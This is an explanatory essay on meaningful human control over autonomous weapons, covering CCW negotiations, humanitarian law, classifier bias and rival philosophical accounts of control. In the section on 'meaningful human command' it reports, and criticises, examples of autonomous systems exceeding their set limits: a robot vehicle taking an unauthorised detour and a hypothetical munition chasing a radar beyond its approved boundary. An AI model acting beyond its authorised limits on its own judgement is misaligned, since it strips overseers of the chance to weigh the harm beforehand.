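# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, and whether bias undermines it

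## What is an autonomous weapon, and what must its users be able to judge?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without a human doing so. Navies have used such weapons since about 1980, mainly to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to handle manually. Governments, lawyers and philosophers widely hold that people must keep meaningful human control over these weapons, which means having enough knowledge, time and power over their use for the effects to be attributable to those people. They disagree about what this requires in practice. Machine learning has made this harder to settle, because a weapon that has learned to recognise targets from examples may make mistakes more often with some people, objects or places than with others, and the person in charge may have no way to notice.

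States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) deals with "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. From 2024 to 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote successive drafts, known as the rolling text, for it to work through. In the United Nations' transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he tells delegates that the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In November the conference gave the group two more years, and Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, reported that states had still not decided whether the eventual instrument will be legally binding.

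### What falls under the definition

The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The United States Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, use similar definitions, but both mention only selecting and engaging. To engage a target is to apply force to it, but the meanings of "identify" and "select" are less clear. Aurel Sari, a law professor at Exeter, points out that there is no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the common working assumption that people define a kind of target and the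 machine finds instances of it.

An autonomous weapon matches sensor readings against a target profile, the set of conditions under which it will apply force. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British campaign group Article 36, explains that every such weapon needs one. According to the group's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the key feature of these weapons is that sensor processing determines the exact object, time and place of the strike. The person who switches the weapon on therefore knows what kind of thing it will hit and roughly where, but may not know which one or when.

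The word "lethal" narrows the definition less than one would expect. An earlier draft, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, tied the word to the capacity to kill a person. The December 2025 version drops that sentence and states only that a weapon is not excluded from the definition merely because it can be used to destroy objects or injure people without killing them.

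Hours before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch put on record how the group understood the definition, by then paragraph 25. The United Nations transcript is machine-made and unofficial, but his meaning is clear enough. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function, and the group had considered but not adopted wording that would have taken those into account. He also explained an exception for weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". That phrase covers a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they instead name a class of objects and the system works out which members of it to strike, the system still falls within the definition.

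Delegates had argued over this exception earlier in the week. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", fearing that the other word order would let a machine choose freely within a broad class. Ireland saw a different loophole, which was that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. The chair's explanation answers Bangladesh's objection but not Ireland's, since a formation correctly identified at noon may include civilians by three.

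### Three weapons and one piece of software

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed and more than twenty other states adopted. In automatic mode it searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, with no operator input during the engagement. It plainly meets the definition, and on the chair's reading it does so even while its crew keeps it in a manual mode, because it still has the automatic capability. Its users need to make a fairly narrow judgement about whether anything other than an incoming missile could be flying towards the ship as a missile does.

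Sari lists the Israeli Harpy among comparable systems. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and dives on a radar whose emissions match its target profile. Its operators choose the area and the category of target, and the munition finds the particular radar, so it also falls inside the definition. The profile describes a radar signal and contains no information about nearby buildings, so the operators have to judge more than the gun's crew does. They also have to make those judgments further ahead.

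Neither weapon needs machine learning. A drone with learned terminal guidance does, and it is the hardest of the three to classify. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "last mile targeting" for guidance in weapons that have only limited autonomy or that lose the link to their operators. If a pilot marks one vehicle on the video feed and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it after the signal drops, a person chose the target and the exception applies. If the pilot instead sends the drone over a road to strike whatever its software recognises as a tank, the drone selects the target. The same drone and software may be able to do both, in which case the chair's emphasis on capability would seem to bring it within the definition however the pilot uses it, though states may well read this differently.

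A decision-support system recommends or ranks targets for a human who decides whether to attack, so it falls outside the definition. Wood and colleagues write that militaries have had such tools since the 1970s, at first using decision trees that experts built by hand and now increasingly using models trained on data. Israel's Habsora is a much-discussed example. According to press accounts that Sari cites, it cross-references intelligence, for instance to check that a flagged phone number is at a given address, and passes suggestions to analysts. Sari distinguishes the two kinds of system by their physical effect. An autonomous weapon applies force itself, while at least one human decision always comes between a decision-support system's recommendation and the use of force.

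The distinction between types of military AI matters for evidence as well as for law. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type often does not carry over to another. A finding about analysts who accept a computer's suggestions, for example, does not necessarily apply to weapons that have no analyst. Still, Sari notes that some automated processes leave the human operator little to do except confirm.

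Human involvement is often described by a person's place in the sequence of an attack. With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", it attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With humans "out of the loop", nobody can intervene after activation. These labels leave out what the person knows, how much time they have, and whether they could realistically refuse. An officer might have to approve every strike but get only ten seconds and a coloured box on a screen. A crew might watch an empty stretch of sea for days, then release a radar-seeking munition there against enemy warships, with fuel for half an hour and no way to recall it. Although only the officer is in the loop, the crew may be better able to predict what will happen. Oversight is only nominal when a person formally approves or supervises but has no real ability to detect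 or prevent a wrong attack.

### What the law requires people to judge

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Some states, including Turkey and the United States, have not joined the Protocol, but many of the rules described below also bind them as customary law.

Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) means that attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Someone therefore has to judge what a target is at the moment of attack. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature. Other objects become military objectives through their use, purpose or location, and can stop being so. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a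 civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian service before the strike, looking the same throughout. This is why the ICRC regards objectives by nature as much safer targets for autonomous weapons. People are even harder to judge than objects, because a soldier who surrenders or lies wounded becomes protected (Article 41) while still wearing the same uniform.

Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The person deciding has to estimate who is near the target and how much military advantage destroying it would bring, then weigh the harm against the advantage without a common unit. A camera can help establish who is nearby, but the military advantage depends on the commander's plan.

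Article 57 requires planners to take precautions in an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that spare civilians where they can, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. To do this, they must judge whether their information is good enough and still current, and whether there is a feasible way to improve it.

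This last rule is the hardest to apply to autonomous weapons, because it raises the question of when verification has to happen. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that operators must complete it before launch. Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty applies to the actual person or object the weapon will strike, and that an operator who has chosen only "trucks of this type" cannot finish verifying a particular truck. The machine must then do some of the verification after activation. Proportionality assessments raise the same problem because they presuppose a verified target. Years earlier, in its statement to the GGE under *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the United States had raised the practical question of in what circumstances a decision-maker may lawfully rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective. To answer that, a person must know how often, and where, the machine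 is wrong.

An earlier check, which SIPRI and others call a legal review, is supposed to supply that knowledge. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts the review itself, and no outside body has to approve the result. The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 adds that states should review later modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. This is a real burden for learned components, since retraining on new data can change a weapon's behaviour even if its hardware stays the same.

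### How a learned component recognises a target

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training data rather than handwritten rules. For example, to build an image classifier that recognises military vehicles, developers gather thousands of pictures, and people label each one as a military vehicle or something else. The classifier starts as a large set of adjustable numbers with arbitrary values, which it uses to convert each picture into an output. A training program measures how far that output is from the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the outputs match most of the labels and, if training has gone well, are also correct for new pictures that resemble the old ones. Because nobody specifies what a tank looks like, the numbers come to reflect whatever features separated the two groups of pictures, which may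 include mud in the pictures as well as the vehicles' turrets.

The classifier gives each new picture a score, say between 0 and 1, and the weapon's software counts the object as a match if the score is above a threshold. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that the object is a tank only if someone has checked the scores against known outcomes in similar conditions. The software can produce a false positive, such as identifying a farm lorry as a military truck, or a false negative, where it misses a real target. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how much doubt to accept, and does so before the attack, perhaps years before. Under Article 50(1), attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but the Protocol does not set a numerical level of doubt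 at which this rule applies.

The same classifier can also be tolerable in one place and disastrous in another. Suppose, for illustration, that it catches 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. On a road with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military, it flags 18 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones, so nearly three in four of its matches are wrong. In a column of only military vehicles, none of its matches would be wrong. To judge how dangerous the weapon is, a user therefore needs to know what is on the road as well as the two percentages.

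### Two things called bias

Delegates in Geneva use the word "bias" for two separate problems. The December 2025 text contains a request that states prevent and mitigate "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", followed by a separate request that they prevent and mitigate automation bias.

Algorithmic bias is systematic error in a system's output that affects some people, objects or places more than others. If the classifier above wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian vehicles in one province and 15 per cent in another, where farmers drive old army lorries, it has an algorithmic bias, and an average over both provinces would hide it. Such bias comes from data and design choices. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, when other evidence should make them doubt it. An analyst shows automation bias if they can see crates of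 fruit on the lorry but approve the strike because the software has marked the lorry as military.

Automation bias and skewed errors can occur separately. People can defer too readily to a system whose errors are spread evenly, and a sceptical person can supervise a system whose errors are skewed. The two do the most damage together, when errors cluster and the person meant to catch them trusts the output. In a decision-support system, that person reviews each recommendation. With an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody looking at the individual target, so automation bias can only affect an earlier decision, when a commander who has read good test results decides that the weapon is fit for a particular road.

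## What would make human control meaningful?

The campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", according to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. In *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy, Article 36 called for a rule of international law requiring such control over individual attacks. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, traces the phrase's influence to a briefing paper for the CCW's 2014 meeting of experts. She writes that campaigners for a ban then began defining autonomous weapons as those that operate without meaningful human control. Under that definition, nobody could meaningfully control one. If an autonomous weapon is instead one that selects and engages targets by itself,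 whether humans can meaningfully control it is an open question, and the main accounts answer it differently.

A hypothetical case helps to separate them. An artillery officer launches a loitering munition into a square area ten kilometres on each side, about the size of Paris. For up to two hours it searches for emissions from one type of air-defence radar, and it dives on the first match. It has one warhead, it disarms itself if it finds nothing, and the officer cannot contact it after launch. Intelligence placed one such radar somewhere in the area that morning. The area also contains farmland, three villages and a busy road.

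### A person for every attack

Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote the group's fullest account for the CCW's 2016 meeting of experts. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, is not exercising control either. They treat the word "meaningful" as a sign that governments still have to work out what lies between these two points, and they propose four elements:

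- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It should degrade gracefully when it malfunctions, and an operator should be able to find out what goals it is pursuing.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome they want, how the technology works and the setting in which it will operate.
- A person acts while that information is still current, and a human, another system or some other process can intervene in time.
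- Identifiable people answer for the result, and they know beforehand that they will.

Roff and Moyes apply this list to each attack, which makes it more demanding for weapons than it would be for a power station. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they infer that the drafters wanted people to judge one attack at a time, at the tactical level. On this reading, a general who approves a campaign does not control the strikes within it just by approving it, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to another without a new human order.

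Roff and Moyes think a promise to comply with the law is not enough, because "attack" has no fixed boundary. If commanders came to call a week of strikes across a province a single attack, they could follow every rule that applies per attack and still exercise judgement only once.

Roff and Moyes concede that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects, and that nobody has settled how far apart these may be or how long the attack may last. The officer's launch probably counts as one attack, because her munition can strike only once. A drone that hit one radar, flew eight kilometres and hit another would be harder to describe as one attack. Her launch still does badly on the second element. Roff and Moyes observe that a wider area, a longer period and a more complex environment each make outcomes harder for a commander to predict, and all three apply here. The officer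 knows that a radar was in the square that morning, but not where it will be when the munition dives or who will be standing next to it.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of experts critical of these weapons, set a stricter test in 2014. As Crootof quotes it, a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", must think actively about the target with enough time to deliberate, and must be able to suspend or abort the attack rapidly. The officer fails the first and last requirements, but so would most artillery crews. Crootof repeats an objection from *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) that people have fought without a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. This is a fair criticism of ICRAC's wording, but being unable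 to call back the munition matters a good deal more, because it may pick its own point two hours after firing, while a shell lands soon after firing, somewhere near the point its crew aimed at.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who helped to found ICRAC, sorts supervision into five levels according to what the person does:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
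3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without anyone's involvement.

Sharkey treats the first level as the ideal. He is much more doubtful about the later levels, partly because people who only have to approve or veto a machine's choice tend to approve it. The munition is at level five. Better intelligence, a smaller square or a better-trained officer would not change that, because the levels describe who selects the target and who starts the attack.

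### What the commander knows before launch

Other accounts give much more weight to preparation. In a primer for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre examined what advocates of meaningful human control had said and how people use weapons today, and identified three components. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. The second is that they have enough information to ensure the action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. The third is that designers, testers and trainers have done their work well enough for operators to control the weapon effectively.

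CNAS (2015) told CCW delegates that such ideas help explain how people control weapons that are not autonomous, but took no position on whether states should adopt the concept. Existing practice will tend to pass a test drawn from it, which makes the test workable for armed forces but less useful to anyone who thinks some weapons already in service are unacceptable.

On this test, the missing link to the munition does not in itself count against the officer, but she needs enough information to judge the strike lawful. The target is easy to assess, because this type of radar is a military objective by its nature. The context is harder, because proportionality requires her to estimate how many civilians will be near a radar whose position she does not know. Her estimate may be good enough if the enemy's crews always set up in open fields, but it won't be if they tend to park behind village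 schools.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, published in 2020 by the ICRC and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, divides control into three kinds of measure. Some limit the weapon, such as its target types, its area of operation and how long it runs. Some limit the environment, by keeping civilians out or by using the weapon only where there are none. The rest concern human-machine interaction, and let people supervise the weapon and intervene. In a 2016 statement that Crootof quotes, the ICRC had already called for strict constraints on the task, the targets, the environment, and the area and time of operation, and for people to be able to oversee the weapon and switch it off.

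The advantage of this scheme is that planners can adjust its limits. An officer who cannot recall her munition can tighten the others. Cutting the search to ten square kilometres and half an hour would reduce the product of area and time to a fortieth of the original. Fewer civilians would be in the search area during that half hour, and the morning's intelligence would have less time to become outdated, though the danger to civilians would not fall in exact proportion. The scheme does not specify how much tightening is enough.

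Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher on military targeting, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate focuses too much on the final moment of an attack. A planned strike involves a long process in which different people set objectives, study possible targets, estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon, carry out the mission and assess the results. She sees human control as a property of that whole process. A pilot who releases a guided bomb on coordinates supplied by colleagues may see almost nothing of the target, but few people would say the bomb is outside human control.

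For Ekelhof, then, whether humans meaningfully controlled the munition depends on the work done before the launch. If analysts had studied where these radars usually set up and who lives nearby, and a planner had compared the munition with the alternatives, there may have been plenty of control before the officer acted. If she launched on a rumour, there was very little. Roff and Moyes would dispute the first conclusion, because they hold that orders from higher levels cannot replace judgement about the particular attack. Dividing control among twenty people also creates a practical problem, because each may assume that someone else has checked what matters.

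### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) approach control through moral responsibility. Some philosophers believe people are responsible for their actions only if they have a power of choice that is not determined by ordinary causes. If so, handing a decision to a machine, which lacks this power, might seem to remove all responsibility. Compatibilists think people can be responsible without this power, even though their actions have causes, provided the process behind the action is of the right kind.

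Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their idea of the right kind of process from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who in 1998 set two conditions for what they called guidance control. First, the process leading to the action must respond to reasons. An agoraphobic may see someone in the street who needs help and accept that they ought to go out, yet be unable to. Their phobia would defeat even a strong reason, so they are not responsible in the way that someone who could not be bothered would be. Second, the process must be the person's own. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin, knowing the result is random, have made that method theirs and cannot blame the coin. This condition is not met when someone acts under brainwashing.

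Fischer and Ravizza described processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to tools, treating an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which its users act. The two conditions then apply to the weapon and everyone involved with it.

**Tracking**, which replaces responsiveness to reasons, requires the whole system of people, software and hardware to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would still respond correctly if the facts were different. It would have to register children if they were near the target, but not if there were none, and change its behaviour to match. A good record is therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well, but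 only by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. They accept that a system that works with probabilities can pass if it is reliable enough for its purpose.

The reasons a weapon tracks can belong to a commander, a designer or a legislator rather than the operator. A munition that stayed out of a protected zone drawn by headquarters could therefore be tracking headquarters' reasons against the wishes of the person who launched it. The account does not specify which reasons are relevant, and people can still disagree about that.

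**Tracing** replaces ownership. A drunk driver may be in no state to make decisions at the moment of a crash, but we hold them responsible because we can trace the crash to their decision to drink before driving. For a weapon, at least one person among those who design or use it must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

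The same person has to meet both requirements, understanding the weapon and accepting responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know exactly where the munition fails but think its use is the army's business, while the officer accepts full responsibility but wrongly believes the munition can tell a military radar from a civilian one. Then nobody both sees the danger and feels bound to act on it. The result is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

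Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that human control can be meaningful without a person at the trigger. What matters morally, in their view, is whether the system would respond to the right reasons and whether someone understands and takes responsibility for what it does. A weapon can meet both conditions even if its commander is far away and made the last decision an hour earlier. They therefore reject the demand by Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro that somebody decide on each individual attack close to the time it happens. They partly agree with Mark Roorda, who thinks that commanders keep control if they properly follow existing targeting procedures such as NATO's, but they doubt that a procedure guarantees understanding. Among other things, a commander would have to judge whether the weapon can comply with the law in the place where it is used, whether the enemy could tamper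 with its software, and whether staff could switch it off in time. Commanders may be unable to judge all this even if a rule requires them to.

The officer's launch does poorly on tracking. Her munition detects only radar emissions, so it would dive even if a school bus broke down beside the radar. But a system can still meet the tracking condition if such situations never arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a driverless car that cannot cope with cyclists but may still be under human control if it has its own lane. Over empty desert, the munition's inability to detect school buses would hardly matter. Tracing would then depend on whether the officer knows how little the munition can detect and accepts responsibility for its mistakes. A learned component also makes both tracking and tracing harder to check, since nobody may know what the system is responding to.

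Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knows a weapon cannot comply with the law, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, has meaningful control over it, because the weapon responds to her reasons even though they are bad. This may seem odd, since a callous officer who did not care about the villages could be in control of the munition, while a conscientious colleague who launched the same munition at the same square would not be. They accept this because their theory is meant to establish whether someone is responsible, and the callous officer clearly is. A state could therefore satisfy tracking and tracing and still commit a war crime, so control in this sense must supplement the rules of distinction and proportionality.

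### Which facts change the verdict

Two variations on the case are useful. In the first, the officer sends the same munition, still without a link, over a stretch of desert that her side has watched for days and knows is empty of civilians. In the second, she sends it over the original farmland, but it transmits a picture before it dives, and an operator has fifteen seconds to stop it.

| Account | Farmland, no link | Watched desert, no link | Farmland, fifteen-second veto |
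|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | No | No, because nobody can abort | Probably not, because there is little time to deliberate |
| Sharkey | No (level five) | No (level five) | Very doubtful (level four) |
| Roff and Moyes | Probably not | Perhaps, if the automatic cut-off counts as intervention | Only if the operator can see enough to judge |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Only with good knowledge of where these radars set up | Yes, with proper testing and training | Only if the picture fills the gaps in what the officer knew |
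| SIPRI and ICRC | Not without tighter limits | Probably, since the empty area makes up for the missing link | Perhaps, if the operator can make real use of the link |
| Ekelhof | Depends on the planning | Depends on the planning | Depends on the planning |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No, for an officer who cares about the villages | Yes, if one person meets both parts of tracing | Only if the operator would notice civilians and stop in time |

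Under most of the accounts, whether control is meaningful depends mainly on what else is in the square. Moving the launch to the desert makes control more meaningful under nearly all of them, but makes no difference to Sharkey or ICRAC, who want a person involved when the machine selects a target. Adding a veto moves the munition up one of Sharkey's levels, but it satisfies the other accounts only if the operator can recognise a bad strike from one picture in fifteen seconds. People may therefore agree on every fact about such a munition and still disagree about whether control over it is meaningful, because some want a human to decide on the particular target and others want a human to have been able to predict the result.

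### Is the phrase too vague to use?

Crootof imagines three states that all support meaningful human control. The first insists on a human in the loop, the second accepts one on the loop, and the third thinks that programming the weapon was control enough, yet all three could sign the same declaration. Definitions don't necessarily help, because they tend to shift the vagueness to other words. If states adopted the components in the CNAS primer, they would still argue about what counts as an "informed" decision or "sufficient" information, and they would still have to settle whether people must control the weapon, its critical functions or the individual attack. Several states told the 2015 meeting of experts that the concept was too vague and subjective.

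Scott Robbins made a similar complaint in 2024, examining "meaningful", "human" and "control" separately to show how many things the phrase can mean. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) draw on him in describing meaningful human control as mainly an academic construct with no universally accepted definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, find that states agree humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but that even those who want to require meaningful human control have not settled what that would involve.

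The best reply comes from Crootof herself, who thinks the vagueness is partly a strength. International law depends on consent, and states often agree on a broad principle first and argue about its content later, as they did with the right to life. The law of weapons already does this by forbidding weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate" and those that cause unnecessary suffering. Both rules exclude the extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement about less clear ones. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already illegal because they are indiscriminate, and the United States replied that mines which switch themselves off are not. Article 36 (2016) likewise says it has always presented "meaningful human control" as a way of structuring the debate.

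The radar case gives this reply some support. Once someone picks an account of meaningful human control, they can use it to judge particular cases and say which fact each judgment depends on. But nobody has to pick one, so a government that only endorses the phrase has not yet ruled out any particular launch. The existing rules against indiscriminate weapons have decades of practice behind them, whereas meaningful human control has mostly been discussed in position papers.

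Crootof would partly limit the vagueness of "meaningful human control" with an "interpretive floor", under which no reading of the term may weaken distinction, proportionality or precautions. Her example is a commander choosing between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a pilot aboard. The bomber may involve more human control, but the munition may be more accurate and kill fewer people, and she would reject any definition that forced the commander to choose the bomber. This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Sharkey, ranks weapons only by how much a person does. Roff and Moyes answer that the rules forming the floor can themselves be reinterpreted. If states may stretch the word "attack" to cover whatever a new weapon can do, the existing rules offer less protection than they seem to, and a separate requirement of control is needed to keep their meaning fixed.

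### Command in place of control

Another group of critics thinks "control" was the wrong word. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing it with "command". Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023, suggesting that commanders set down in advance what a weapon may do in various situations, much as patients write advance directives about their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. They want commanders to treat capable machines roughly as they treat those subordinates.

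They take control to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They argue that the drawbacks of this are too great in war, because it gives up the speed that was the reason for using the machine and needs a steady radio link, which the enemy can jam. They add that armed forces already assign responsibility through the chain of command, so somebody always answers for a machine's actions.

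Their example is an unarmed robot vehicle that has to carry a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report but has no signal, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander later approves. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as a success because the vehicle served the commander's purpose when it could not follow the order exactly.

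The same initiative is more dangerous in a weapon. Suppose the radar drives out of the officer's square, and the munition assigned to destroy it before friendly aircraft arrive follows it across the boundary. The strike would still serve the commander's purpose, but the boundary marks the area where people had estimated the danger to civilians, and nobody had done so for the land beyond it. An unplanned detour takes only a few minutes, so the commander can approve it later, but approving an unplanned strike later can't protect anyone who was nearby.

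Defenders of control can also point out that Hepworth and colleagues attack a narrow version of it. Neither Horowitz and Scharre nor Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a constant link, and tracing exists because a chain of command can be complete even if no one in it understands the weapon. Command does not remove the need for control either. Roff and Moyes note that the law holds commanders responsible for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes only if they had "effective control" over those subordinates. Unlike a munition, a human subordinate can also recognise an unlawful order, refuse it and stand trial.

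Hepworth and colleagues have a good point about the radio link, since a weapon that is safe only while somebody can reach it becomes dangerous when the enemy jams the link. Giving the weapon clear orders in advance is one way to address this. The officer could tell her munition to stay inside the square, keep 500 metres away from the villages and disarm itself if it lost track of its own position. If she could rely on it to obey even when that meant losing the radar, she would have much of what tracking requires.

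## What have states agreed about human control, and what have they refused?

Governments first discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014. They held informal meetings of experts until 2016, then set up the GGE, and in 2019 endorsed eleven guiding principles, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In its 2019 report, the group agreed that people must apply distinction, proportionality and precautions through a responsible chain of command. It also accepted that the law might require people to intervene in a weapon's operation where feasible.

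None of this created new law. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, most states wanted to start negotiating binding rules but could not get the necessary consensus. The campaign organisation Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible. In 2023 the parties agreed that the GGE would spend three years formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the group would draft the contents before anyone had decided whether the instrument would be a treaty. Opponents of a treaty could take part without agreeing to one, but they had good reason to treat every "must" in the draft as a possible future obligation.

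### The control provisions of December 2025

Robert in den Bosch's early drafts went further than his later ones. According to Digital Watch's summary, the version of 8 November 2024 included a ban on using LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. A state could have broken that rule even if it struck only lawful targets. The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 no longer included the ban. Under that text, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the weapons comply with international law, and states "should" provide it through a list of measures. Belgium later reminded the group that it and many others had started from "meaningful human control", so this wording was itself a compromise.

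The same draft does firmly prohibit using LAWS if their effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires in the circumstances. The measures on control are suggested ways to comply with that prohibition.

Under the first, a responsible chain of command and control must operate the weapon. A human must assess the legal obligations, particularly those concerning the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and must give due regard to ethical considerations. This puts someone in charge of the decision but does not by itself give them knowledge of the weapon, so other clauses cover testing, training and instructions.

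The people responsible for using the weapon should also be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately. They can do this partly by limiting its types of target, how long and where it operates, and how many engagements it may undertake on its own. Limiting the number of engagements partly addresses Roff and Moyes's worry that commanders could call a week of strikes a single attack. Without that limit, a drone carrying ten small bombs could choose ten separate targets after one human decision. If its commander limits it to two engagements, somebody has to authorise any further ones.

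States should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Mission parameters are the instructions people set, such as where to search and what to search for. Without this safeguard, a weapon that kept learning in flight might gradually widen its target profile beyond what its commander had approved.

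States should also ensure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, so a weapon that nobody can contact may still comply if it switches itself off. They should also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects". Read literally, the last condition would exclude weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants states to ban.

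The artillery officer's radar-seeking munition would meet most of the requirements on this list. It already has limits on target type, area, time and number of strikes, and it disarms itself. But she would struggle to meet the requirement to adequately anticipate its effects, because she does not know where the radar will be. None of the measures specifies a numerical limit. The ICRC later acknowledged that they set no maximum area or time, and argued that armed forces already follow such practices with existing weapons.

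### Why the order of the words mattered

The chair's draft final report, circulated in July 2026, kept the phrase "human judgement and control" and, according to Norway, made clear that it does not necessarily mean constant direct human control. For the September session, in den Bosch suggested "control and human judgment" instead. Under this proposal, people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with IHL. Delegates spent much of an afternoon on this, according to the United Nations transcript. The transcript is again machine-made and may not have the exact wording of their proposals.

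The new word order separates "human" from "control". Israel welcomed this because "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, could suggest that people must control the system throughout its operation. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its parameters, plan a mission or switch it on, and need not supervise it continuously afterwards. Israel also objected to the chair's requirement that people determine that the use will comply, since this might mean a person has to make that determination each time.

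The United Kingdom focused more on how armed forces work. It wanted humans to keep making the judgements needed to apply the law, but said that direct human action is only one of the controls that put those judgements into effect. Other controls may apply to the weapon itself or to how and where forces use it. On this view, a commander could judge that a strike would be lawful only north of a river and rely on a boundary in the weapon's software to keep the strike there.

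Singapore thought the edits were moving in the right direction but objected to a proposal from Ireland. Ireland would accept the new order if the text also required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which it said contradicts autonomy and is impossible when a missile is seconds away. It also wanted to keep the word "anticipated", because the legality of an attack depends on what people could expect beforehand and does not require perfect prediction.

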